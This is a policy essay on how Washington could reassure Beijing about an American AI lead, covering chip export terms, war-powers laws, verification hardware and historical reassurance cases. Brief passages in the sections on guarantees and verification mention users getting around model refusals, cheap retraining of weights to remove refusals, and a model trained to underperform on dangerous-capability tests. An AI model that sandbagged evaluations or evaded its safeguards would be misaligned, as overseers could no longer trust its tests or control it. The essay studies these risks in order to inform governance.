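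A fixed performance limit of 21,000 TPP becomes stricter each year as American chips improve. Washington might instead allow any chip with up to half the TPP of the best one on sale in America. If the best chip were the B200, the limit would be 18,000 TPP, which would allow the H200 but not the MI325X. American companies would still have better chips under this formula, and China would know in advance roughly what it could buy. Buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so the formula would also need a limit on volume, such as the one in the January rule.

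Controlling only military uses would be the most reassuring change and the hardest to enforce. BIS would approve civilian buyers unless it had evidence against them. The exemption for recommender systems shows that American officials are willing to treat some uses differently, but the same general-purpose model can have both civilian and military uses.

Rented computing offers a partial solution, because a data center operator in Singapore or Malaysia can check who its customers are and disconnect one that breaks the rules. American officials could inspect those sites much more easily than sites in China. The operator's ability to disconnect customers would make Washington willing to allow the business, but it would also make Beijing reluctant to depend on it, because an operator who can disconnect a military user can also disconnect everyone else if Washington demands it.

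Washington could also promise notice of any new restriction, perhaps six months, and let companies complete existing contracts. The November rule took effect the day it was published, before the public could comment. Advance notice would let Chinese companies stockpile chips, so BIS would probably insist on an exception for proven smuggling. That exception would have to be narrow, or officials could use it to justify almost any restriction without notice.

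Finally, licenses could run for a fixed term, such as three years, with a penalty if Washington ended them early. The government could hold the 25 percent charge in a separate account and refund it to the buyers if it cut off their supply. On sales of $2.4 billion, the refund would be about $600 million. That would not deter a government close to a decisive strategic advantage, but it might discourage reversals as casual as those of 2025. A law would bind later presidents more firmly, though the current Senate proposals would instead give Congress more power to review chip licenses.

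If half of restrained governments but only 15 percent of dominance-seeking ones would adopt this whole package, the observer's confidence that the United States seeks dominance would fall from 80 percent to 55 percent. If the package were easy to cancel, perhaps 35 percent of dominance-seeking governments would accept it for a year or two, and the observer's confidence would fall only to 74 percent. The fixed term and its penalty therefore matter at least as much as the number of chips.

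### The case against selling more chips

The strongest objection is that selling chips to China adds to its power, whatever the sale is meant to signal. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so 600,000 of them would have more than seven times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center. China's leaders might feel reassured today and still use that computing power against American forces ten years from now, because the type-shift problem applies to Beijing's intentions as well as Washington's.

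A rule against military use may not keep AI chips from China's military. CSIS argued in 2022 that American controls can't effectively single out the military, because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to give the armed forces the best commercial AI. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites CNAS research that named China's top nuclear weapons laboratory among the blacklisted organizations getting around the controls.

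Triolo replies that China's most advanced AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. He adds that no government would let its military contractors send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. That seems right for secret weapons work, but CSIS also describes how iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to restricted Nvidia chips through third parties. And an army doesn't have to rent computing power abroad if it can use a model that a civilian company has trained there.

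Critics also argue that the controls don't work. Triolo points to DeepSeek, which produced advanced models despite them. However, Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Chinese companies' strong demand for the H200 suggests that they are short of computing power. If the controls did barely slow China, relaxing them would do little to reassure Beijing, because Washington would be giving up little. Relaxing them would be a much stronger signal if they slow China a great deal, but it would also be much riskier.

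A better reply is that the United States can tolerate a limited sale, because Horinger and all 600,000 H200s together would still have less computing power than SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone. Withholding chips also carries a risk. Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI using chips from Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. Nobody can say with confidence whether selling H200s would reduce that danger enough to outweigh what it would add to China's strength in a war.

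Washington can avoid much of this dilemma by starting with the steps that transfer the least power. It could publish the controls' purpose and promise notice of changes without letting China buy more chips, and a government that relied on surprise restrictions would not want to do either. The November rule offers an early opportunity because it gives data centers that already serve large Chinese customers until about February 17, 2027, to obtain licenses. Before then, BIS could approve the civilian work it considers safe and publish its reasons for refusing the rest.

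## Promises not to exploit an AI lead

Selling more chips to China would shrink the American lead in AI. The United States could instead keep its lead and try to prove that it would never use that lead to threaten another state's survival. Patell and Guest, who have the fullest proposal for this strategy, call it restraint. American companies could keep building as fast as they liked, so Washington would give up less than it would by slowing AI development or preserving a balance of AI power. But Beijing would have to take more on trust. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of their near-term measures would be enough, though they hope that several together might be.

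### Who may order a first strike

The simplest measure is declaratory policy, a government's public statements about what it will or won't do with its weapons. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States promise never to carry out a first strike, which they define as a preemptive attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They include drone and cyber attacks as well as nuclear ones, so the promise would cover the disarming strike that the Lima and Shenzhen pledges don't rule out. A president could issue it in a national security memorandum or add it to the standing rules of engagement, which tell commanders when they may use force.

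The promise would need to define a first strike carefully. If the two countries were already fighting a conventional war over Taiwan and American forces began destroying China's nuclear launchers, Washington might call this a normal wartime operation, while Beijing would see the first strike it had feared. Even a well-worded promise would prove little, because a president planning a first strike would also make it, and the next president could cancel it.

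Congress could make a first strike harder to order. The Constitution requires its approval for a formal war, but presidents have often used "limited" force without it. The War Powers Resolution then requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Government lawyers have found ways around these limits, arguing that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities" and that those on Syria in 2018 were not war "in the constitutional sense". The Trump administration also argued that it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear program in 2025. Chinese nuclear planners have presumably studied that precedent.

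Patell and Guest propose a law that would require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. Members of Congress introduced broader war powers bills in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none passed. The 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that the president expected to last more than a week. It might not have applied to a first strike by autonomous weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

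An attack by hacking or sabotage might instead count as covert action, an operation in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees beforehand. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, and can renew that restriction after 180 days. The president can also skip advance notice, as long as the committees hear about the operation "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest would replace that phrase with a deadline, bar renewal of the restriction, and extend notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force.

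Beijing could learn more about US intentions from these laws than from a memorandum. A disarming strike depends on surprise, and a president who had to consult dozens of legislators might lose it. A president with no such plan would give up much less, especially if the law exempted small operations such as hostage rescues. A law is also harder to undo than a memorandum. But Congress might approve the strike, or a president might ignore the law. Patell and Guest mainly hope that defying Congress would hurt a president more at home than breaking a promise to China.

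### Secret programs and the people who run them

The Pentagon would probably develop the weapons that most worry Beijing in Special Access Programs, which have extra security rules for its most sensitive secrets. If the defense secretary waives normal reporting to Congress for such a program, only the chair, the ranking member and two designated staff members of each defense and intelligence committee learn the details.

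Patell and Guest would bar these waivers for weapons derived from AI by changing Pentagon policy or, more firmly, the law. The Pentagon would also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. Its under secretary for policy, who helps oversee the secret programs, would join talks with foreign governments.

China would see the new rule but none of the reports written under it. It would have to rely on members of Congress to object to a plan for dominance, and many of them might support one. Still, a full committee is harder to mislead than four people and more likely to leak.

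A president could also choose officials with a record of caring about other states' sovereignty or using force sparingly. Patell and Guest consider this weak evidence by itself, because foreign governments may not know an official's record and great power might change the official's views. The president can also replace most officials at will. But appointments allow for public questions. For example, senators could ask the nominee to lead the new Autonomous Warfare Command whether autonomous weapons should ever attack another country's nuclear forces.

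### Sovereignty in model specifications

A model specification is a document that describes how an AI system should behave, which its developer then trains it to follow, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for national sovereignty to these documents. The United States has already promised such respect in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué it issued with China in 1972. A model trained this way might refuse to help plan the destruction of a foreign government.

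Such training sometimes fails, so Patell and Guest would also have government officials audit any removal of the restriction, let as few people as possible use unrestricted models, and follow a public process when amending the specification. Someone planning an illegal attack would then have to ask colleagues for an unrestricted model, and one of them might object.

American policy in 2026 has moved in the opposite direction. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon might also punish a company that added a sovereignty rule on its own, so the Pentagon would have to request the rule. Because such a request would now be surprising, Beijing would learn more from it than it might have a year earlier.

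The two governments would also disagree about what sovereignty means. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could claim that any model that helped defend the island violated the rule. A narrower rule, against helping to disarm a nuclear power or overthrow its government, would avoid much of this dispute.

### Chips held in escrow

Patell and Guest describe three further mechanisms as speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and they are not sure that it should. The mechanisms are meant for a future in which the danger of preventive war has become severe.

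The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips to money, because if the money were returned on a fixed date, Washington could wait until then and attack the next day. The United States could keep large numbers of chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy them.

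The deposit would deter an aggressive government only if the government would lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain by attacking. Suppose such a government valued dominating China at $300 billion, or about 1 percent of the American economy. That is surely too low, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. A deposit of 16 million chips at $25,000 each would be worth $400 billion, so attacking would leave the government $100 billion worse off, and it would hold back.

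Even this deposit would be enormous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The United States might also use its new weapons to take its chips back. If it had a 50 percent chance of success, its expected loss would fall to $200 billion and the attack would be worth making. The deposit would then have to be $600 billion, or 24 million chips. The host could make recovery less likely by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, so American planners would have to strike two countries at once to get them back.

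AI-driven growth would steadily weaken the escrow. Suppose AI tripled the size of the American economy and the value of dominating China rose with it to $900 billion, while newer chips reduced the value of the deposited ones to $100 billion. Breaking the promise would then bring a net gain of $800 billion, even if the United States were certain to lose its deposit. Washington could keep adding chips, but the deposit would have to grow as fast as the value of dominance. Patell and Guest also mention depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts, though a president seems unlikely to call off a war to recover them.

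Chips have one advantage over money because the host could interrupt whatever was running on them. An attack that depended on those chips might fail halfway through, so American commanders would presumably keep their most important systems at home.

The escrow would also expose the United States to new risks. The host might seize the chips for its own reasons. In Patell and Guest's model, Washington loses its deposit if China attacks first, so a restrained government that failed to reassure Beijing would face a war and lose the chips it had deposited.

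### Weapons that fire only in defense

In 1986, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A shield might, for example, unlock only after its sensors had detected an attack. Permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized people from firing nuclear weapons, are only a partial precedent, because an active shield would have to restrain the government that owned it.

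Patell and Guest list several conditions for this to work. China would need to be confident that the United States hadn't removed the limits or built replacements without them. Shields would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or the other weapons could carry out the attack. And the sensors would have to be impossible for either side to fool. An American commander might fake an incoming attack to unlock the weapons, while China might hide a real one to keep them locked.

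Limits based on location would be simpler, because a weapon would only have to detect its location, not determine who started a war. Patell and Guest give the example of an American nuclear missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. But that missile also could not retaliate against the rival, so the limit makes more sense for drones and other weapons that the United States doesn't need for nuclear deterrence.

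Defensive weapons can also make a first strike more attractive. A missile interceptor already works much like an active shield, because it fires only at incoming missiles. But if the United States first destroyed most of China's nuclear forces with other weapons, its interceptors could shoot down the few missiles China launched in return. To prevent this, a shield would have to detect that China was retaliating and hold its fire, and no American government would want to buy one that did.

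Automatic degradation is the last of the three mechanisms. If sensors detected an American first strike, a preset system would lock or destroy important American assets. It might cut power to military data centers. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a similar structure. Any party could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the council voted to keep them suspended. When Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, China and Russia refused to recognize the result, so even an automatic penalty may depend on other governments' cooperation.

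A false alarm would be much more dangerous here than in a sanctions dispute. China or a third party could forge evidence of an American attack to shut down American defenses just before launching an attack of its own. An override would reduce that danger, but it would also let an American president cancel the punishment.

### Four obstacles to a guarantee

A foreclosure guarantee would go further than any penalty, because it would make the hostile act very hard or impossible. Patell and Guest consider two versions for AI. Developers could build models that lacked the abilities needed for dominance, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or models that had these abilities but refused to use them, even on a president's orders. If Beijing were certain that either safeguard was in place, it would no longer need to trust Washington's intentions.

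Nobody yet knows how to build such a model reliably. As a model becomes more capable in general, it may acquire dangerous skills its developers never sought, and users often find ways around its refusals. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued that companies already struggle to monitor and control new models, citing cybersecurity incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute.

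If American developers did succeed, China would still need proof that every powerful American model it knew about was safe, and that there were no others. Testing a model once would not be enough, because anyone who has its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. The United States would therefore have to show that nobody had changed the model since the test.

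A safe model could still contribute to dangerous inventions. It might refuse to design weapons but help engineers develop a much better underwater sensor for studying whales, which the US Navy could also use to track Chinese submarines. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful science.

Finally, a restricted model might help build an unrestricted successor. This is pressing because, according to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to take over AI research entirely by 2028. Each model could refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same guarantee. But if that worked, people might be unable to correct a badly written rule. Patell and Guest also warn that someone could use the same technique to make a harmful rule permanent.

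### Checking models and chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor. The second processor monitors all data entering or leaving the AI chip. It can sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing" without revealing the model or the exact amount. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret signing key, and it can also be set to destroy the chip. The design would be open source so that both governments could examine it.

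The second processor could also enforce rules. It might block a large training job unless several governments had approved it, or require a software update every three months to keep working. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the United States could even let China run advanced American models on sealed chips. China could use the models privately and the United States couldn't withdraw them, but China couldn't copy them or remove their safeguards. This would share the lead, which would require much more of the United States than promising not to exploit it.

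They are confident that some version is technically feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms of this general kind and found that the ones most useful for checking treaties were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that measure their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work had begun in April 2026, these chips would not be common until late 2031 at the earliest, well after the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated.

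Some cruder methods are available now. Inspectors can visit data centers, read electricity meters and examine cloud companies' billing records. Ansari also describes software that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who were trying to disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a June 2026 conference paper, proposes recording all the traffic between a data center and the outside world. Neither government would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The recording would provide raw evidence of what the chips had been doing, but inspectors would still need other methods to tell whether that activity complied with an agreement.

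IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and that few of the promising technologies have working prototypes. It recommends building a fully verifiable data center and paying rival teams to cheat on mock agreements. Until the technology improves, governments that want a reliable agreement would probably have to accept large-scale inspections or shut down data centers.

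These methods apply only to data centers that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easily a government could find the others. Their results for sites that nobody is trying to hide are roughly as follows, with size in H100 equivalents.

| Size of site | Power | What is visible from outside | Chance of detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | Good |
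| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden data centers of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. China's Horinger site falls within that range, so Beijing couldn't be certain that the United States had no secret data center of the same size. It could be much more confident that there was no secret site the size of Colossus 2, which is far larger. That should be fairly reassuring as long as dominance would require a site that large, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

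Chip sales offer another check. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Even a perfect count of chips would not reveal what a model can do. A developer could train a model to perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. They also doubt that anyone could list all the dangerous abilities in advance. For the next several years, then, China could learn a good deal about how much AI the United States was running, but much less about whether that AI could help the United States dominate.

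### Settling for less than a guarantee

Other proposals for restraint depend less on new technology. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND suggests that the United States and China each promise not to attack the other's AI industry. He offers this as an alternative to strategies based on threats of sabotage. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the other.

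This promise has an advantage over a pledge about weapons that don't exist yet. A government seeking permanent dominance would want to be able to stop China from catching up, so it would have more to lose by giving up sabotage. China could also test the promise every day, since it would probably notice if its data centers began to fail, although it might struggle to prove who was responsible. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem on their own. He also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities and to make its AI industry and society much more resistant to attack.

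*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also centers on resilience. It proposes that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare to counter its rivals' AI weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. If an attack on American data centers would achieve little, Washington has less need to convince Beijing that attacking is unnecessary. But stronger protection would also remove one of China's few ways to stop an American bid for dominance, which could make Chinese leaders more anxious and more inclined to act before the protection was complete.

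Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for a broader kind of restraint in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), with fewer overseas military commitments, more trade and diplomacy, and less punitive economic policies toward China. In their view, a Chinese gain in AI matters only if it becomes large enough to threaten American security. They don't propose any promise about how the United States would use a lead, but a government that followed their advice for years would build the record of restraint that made assurances somewhat more believable in the experiment by Cebul and colleagues. That record would be hard to fake, because a government seeking dominance would have to give up bases and chances to coerce others. But Lonergan and Jensen point out that overseas raids and threats to seize territory marked the first year of Trump's second term.

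Some researchers would reject all of these strategies because they allow the race to continue. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favor building the means for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development.

### When a promise announces a weapon

Promising not to misuse a weapon may lead a rival to think the weapon is coming. If the Pentagon suddenly changed its rules for secret programs to cover "AI-derived weapons", Chinese analysts might conclude that it had one. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such a conclusion could speed up the race or even help provoke a preventive war. They raise a similar concern about revising Directive 3000.09.

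Whether a promise backfires depends on which belief it changes more. The imaginary planner in Beijing arrived at a 10 percent risk of domination by multiplying estimates of 40, 50 and 50 percent. Suppose an American promise lowered the last estimate, the chance that the United States would want to dominate China, to 40 percent. But suppose it also raised the middle one, the chance that the United States would get a decisive advantage if one was possible, to 70 percent. The overall risk would rise to 11 percent. If the middle estimate rose only to 55 percent, the overall risk would fall to 9 percent.

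Patell and Guest expect the benefit to outweigh the harm, because a new rule would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was near; the weapon might just as well be a modest improvement. The rule would also surprise China less because American officials have already called the technology "super intelligence" and promised a "decisive and enduring" advantage. However, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem skeptical of large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems. A solemn American promise about AI superweapons might persuade some of them to take the possibility more seriously.

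Washington could reduce this risk by writing its rules to cover all weapons and adopting them through routine legislation, such as the annual defense bill. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before trying to disarm a nuclear power would apply to AI weapons without mentioning them.

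## Three earlier attempts to reassure a rival

American promises about AI are too recent to have much of a record, so this section looks at three older attempts to reassure a rival. For most of the period since 2002, Washington has told Beijing that American missile defenses are not aimed at China. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Between 1985 and 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions to convince the West that his country was no longer a threat. Only Gorbachev clearly changed his rival's mind, and scholars still disagree about how he did it.

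### Missile defenses "not directed at China"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a small number of missile interceptors. Since neither country could block a retaliatory strike, neither had much to gain by striking first. China never joined the treaty but benefited from it, because it also limited defenses against Chinese missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in June 2002, citing the danger from terrorists and "rogue states".

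Beijing had reasons to doubt that explanation. In the 1960s, the United States had justified a limited missile defense by pointing to China's new nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability*. The withdrawal added to Chinese anxiety, as did a growing belief that Washington wanted "absolute security" for itself.

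Later administrations tried to calm these fears. Under Barack Obama, State Department spokesperson Victoria Nuland said the missile defense systems planned for Asia were designed to counter North Korean missiles and were "not directed at China", according to RTTNews' *US Pacific Rim missile defense not aiming China*. She added that the systems would do nothing unless someone had already fired a missile.

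The small size of the American system supported this assurance. The Heritage Foundation (2021), which favors missile defense, counted 44 interceptors protecting the American homeland, with plans for 64. If crews fired four at each incoming warhead, 44 interceptors could engage only 11, and China had many more.

But Chinese planners have to consider what would survive an American first strike. Suppose, for illustration, that China had 100 warheads able to reach the United States, a surprise attack destroyed 90 of them, and the United States fired four interceptors at each survivor. Its 44 interceptors could then engage all ten. If China had 300 warheads and lost the same share, 30 would survive and at least 19 would get through. A defense that looks trivial in peacetime could therefore matter a great deal to a country with a small arsenal, even if the United States built it only to stop North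 Korean missiles.

In 2016 Washington and Seoul agreed to place a THAAD battery, a system for shooting down shorter-range missiles, in South Korea. American officials said it was only for defense against North Korea. *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren 2025) recounts how China responded with a long campaign of economic pressure on South Korea. Chinese officials were especially worried about the battery's radar, which could look deep into China if its crew ran it in a different mode. They couldn't tell which mode it was in by observing it.

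American policy documents sent a mixed message. When the Pentagon's 2019 missile defense review described China as a threat, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of a Cold War mentality, according to CGTN's *China firmly opposes U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Review*. In its 2022 review, the Pentagon said the United States would rely on nuclear deterrence, not homeland interceptors, to deal with large Chinese and Russian missile attacks. But it published that review with a defense strategy that called China its "pacing challenge", as quoted in Andrew Erickson's *Key China Content! From New 2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022).

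Trump abandoned the assurance on January 27, 2025, when he ordered a missile shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". In May he presented the plan, by then called Golden Dome, with a price of $175 billion and a target date of 2029. Even if earlier officials were sincere, their assurance lasted only until a president wanted a different policy, which is an example of the type-shift problem.

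Beijing responded harshly. On May 8 China and Russia jointly warned that a shield against "peer opponents" would seriously endanger strategic stability. They objected especially to plans to disable missiles before launch, which Chinese experts associate with a preemptive strike. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the United States "obsessed" with absolute security, according to CBS News' *China says Trump's "Golden Dome" missile defense plan increases risk* (2025). Guo Xiaobing, who directs arms control research at a state-affiliated institute in Beijing, fairly read Trump's order as a move from defending against rogue states to defending against major powers.

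Other Chinese commentators doubted that Golden Dome would work. Van Oudenaren describes an article on a state-run website that cited an American estimate that stopping ten missiles would take 16,000 interceptors, as well as a former Pentagon official who was far more optimistic. The article concluded that a working shield would upset the nuclear balance, and that building one that didn't work would show how reckless Washington was. A reader who accepts both arguments would take the project as evidence of hostility whether or not the shield worked.

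### How much of China's nuclear growth comes from disbelief

The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. The first-strike arithmetic shows why a government that distrusted American assurances might want that many, but the timing doesn't fit well with missile defense as the cause. The buildup began almost two decades after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the number of American homeland interceptors barely changed while China's arsenal tripled. Golden Dome came after the buildup had already started.

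China's choice of weapons is better evidence that missile defense mattered. American officials said that in 2021 China sent a vehicle around the globe before it released a glider, while China said it had tested a spacecraft. Such a system could let a warhead approach from a direction that interceptors in Alaska don't cover. A country worried only about having too few warheads would not need that route.

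Beijing may also have believed that existing American defenses were limited but expected them to improve. M. S. Prathibha, writing for an Indian defense institute, lists Chinese confidence in future American breakthroughs among the reasons for China's response. Nuclear forces take many years to build, so planners must prepare for the defenses they expect. Assurances about today's interceptors would do little to ease their concerns, and the same applies to assurances about today's AI.

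Other factors could explain much of the growth, including a possible war over Taiwan, American conventional weapons accurate enough to hit missile silos, and the wish to have a great power's arsenal. Tong Zhao, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2020), found it hard to separate China's military worries about missile defense from its worries about American alliances in Asia. China had also mixed concerns about its nuclear deterrent with many unrelated complaints, which made it harder for Washington to know what would reassure it.

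China's disbelief therefore probably made its force larger and more varied, but it doesn't seem to account for most of the recent increase. The assurances were also a weak test of whether reassurance can work. Making them required no sacrifice, and the small number of interceptors was little evidence of American intentions, because even a government that wanted a defense against every missile couldn't have afforded one.

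A more convincing step would be for the United States to forgo a defense that it could afford and China could see. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, suggests that Washington refrain from expanding missile defense in the Indo-Pacific and tell Beijing why. Washington would be making a real sacrifice, because its allies would be more exposed to North Korea.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

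On November 25, 1969, Nixon unilaterally ended the American program for making weapons out of bacteria and viruses, and in February 1970 he gave up toxin weapons too. No treaty yet required either step. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks while American and foreign reporters watched, and it began converting its former weapons laboratories to cancer research.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972. A British draft had included verification and a ban on weapons research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to slides by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg (University of Maryland, 2019). The treaty banned an entire class of weapons without giving anyone the right to inspect laboratories.

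By then Soviet leaders had already decided on a much larger program. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The aim was to use genetic engineering to make diseases such as plague deadlier or harder to treat. An organization called Biopreparat ran much of the work under cover of a civilian drug industry. The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the day it signed and kept the program going for about twenty years.

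Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was real, but it was weak evidence of American intentions. American officials had concluded that the weapons were not militarily useful, and the United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons. A president who wanted to dominate the Soviet Union could have made the same choice to save money and discourage smaller countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

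It was also hard to check. Reporters could watch workers destroy a known stockpile, but they couldn't show that no other existed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four officials through former weapons buildings that the army had recently left. He complained afterward that the visit had been superficial. An honest inspector might have said the same, since he couldn't tell from an empty laboratory where its scientists had gone.

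### What Soviet leaders believed about Nixon's decision

The best evidence of disbelief comes from scientists who worked in the Soviet program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that all the scientists they interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the Americans were still making biological weapons. Some of them thought the briefings were crude appeals to patriotism. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals also claimed in an American magazine that the United States had worked on "genetic weapons" for years.

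This shows what officials told others, but not what they believed. The documents behind the decision are still secret, and the scientists who talked were not senior enough to have seen them. Zilinskas infers that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their own reports that the American program had ended. He also infers that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet program, told colleagues that Washington had merely moved the work to companies and universities. Smirnov probably made that argument, since it was useful to him and almost impossible to disprove, but nobody has found a record of it.

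American intelligence may have made matters worse. In the 1960s the United States used double agents to mislead the Soviet Union about American biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, the agents falsely reported that a secret American program continued. The deception ended in mid-1971, after an official who heard about it alerted the White House. Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that false beliefs seem at least to have led Soviet officials to make more of an anthrax weapon.

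There is little evidence that Washington's deception undermined its own attempt at reassurance. Leitenberg calls the deception "inconceivably stupid" in his University of Maryland slides, but he also reports that it appears in none of the available Politburo papers and that no Soviet informant had heard of it.

Soviet leaders may instead have believed Nixon and had other reasons to pursue the weapons. Leitenberg suggests that some Soviet officials saw the end of the American program as a chance to gain an advantage. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov supported the new weapons as a way to get money for genetics, and former colleagues recalled him saying that leaders who wouldn't fund ten drugs would fund one weapon. If these were the main motives, better proof of Nixon's sincerity might have changed nothing, because reassurance can only restrain a government that is acting out of fear. Such proof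 might even have encouraged Soviet leaders by showing them that they had no competition.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and soon began making concessions. Some were gestures he could reverse, but in others he gave up forces that the Soviet Union had spent decades building.

| Soviet step | Cost to Moscow | How outsiders could check | First American response |
|---|---|---|---|
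| Nuclear test moratorium, August 1985 to February 1987 | A pause in weapons development | Seismometers abroad and, from 1986, near the Soviet test site | Called it propaganda and kept testing |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, December 1987 | 1,846 missiles, against 846 American ones | Inspectors at bases and outside a missile factory | Ratified it in 1988 |
| Cuts announced in December 1988 | 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks | Satellites and observers on the ground | Asked for time to review policy |
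| Staying out of the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 | Control of its allies | Anyone could see it | Began to treat the Cold War as ending |

The moratorium did little to reassure the Reagan administration. American officials noted that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, so it gave up little by pausing, and Moscow resumed testing as soon as it lost patience. Gorbachev conceded much more in the INF Treaty, which eliminated all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors into military sites that earlier Soviet leaders had kept closed as a matter of principle.

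On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by a tenth without waiting for the West to do the same. He promised to cut 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft, and to withdraw 50,000 soldiers from Eastern Europe. These steps addressed the West's greatest fear, a surprise invasion by Soviet tanks.

Gorbachev also took risks at home. Savranskaya and Blanton (2008), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*, show that he kept the actual numbers from most of the Politburo because he expected opposition. He also refused to publish the full military budget, telling colleagues that his new foreign policy would "go to hell" if the world learned that Moscow spent over twice as much as Washington on its military. His generals' anger over the cuts later contributed to the attempted coup of August 1991.

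### When American officials changed their minds

Ronald Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union before the tank cuts. In Moscow in May 1988, a reporter asked whether he still considered it an evil empire. Reagan said no, and that he had been talking about "another time, another era". By then he had signed the INF Treaty, met Gorbachev four times and watched Soviet troops begin to leave Afghanistan.

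The intelligence agencies were slower. Two weeks before the United Nations speech, they judged that Moscow would prefer cuts by both sides, and that any cuts it announced on its own would mainly make its remaining units better at fighting NATO. While Gorbachev spoke, Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, was testifying to senators in a closed session, where he dismissed a "totally unfounded story of very large cuts". News of the 500,000-troop cut arrived before the hearing ended. Savranskaya and Blanton take his testimony as a sign that the agencies based their conclusions more on old assumptions about Soviet behavior than on their evidence.

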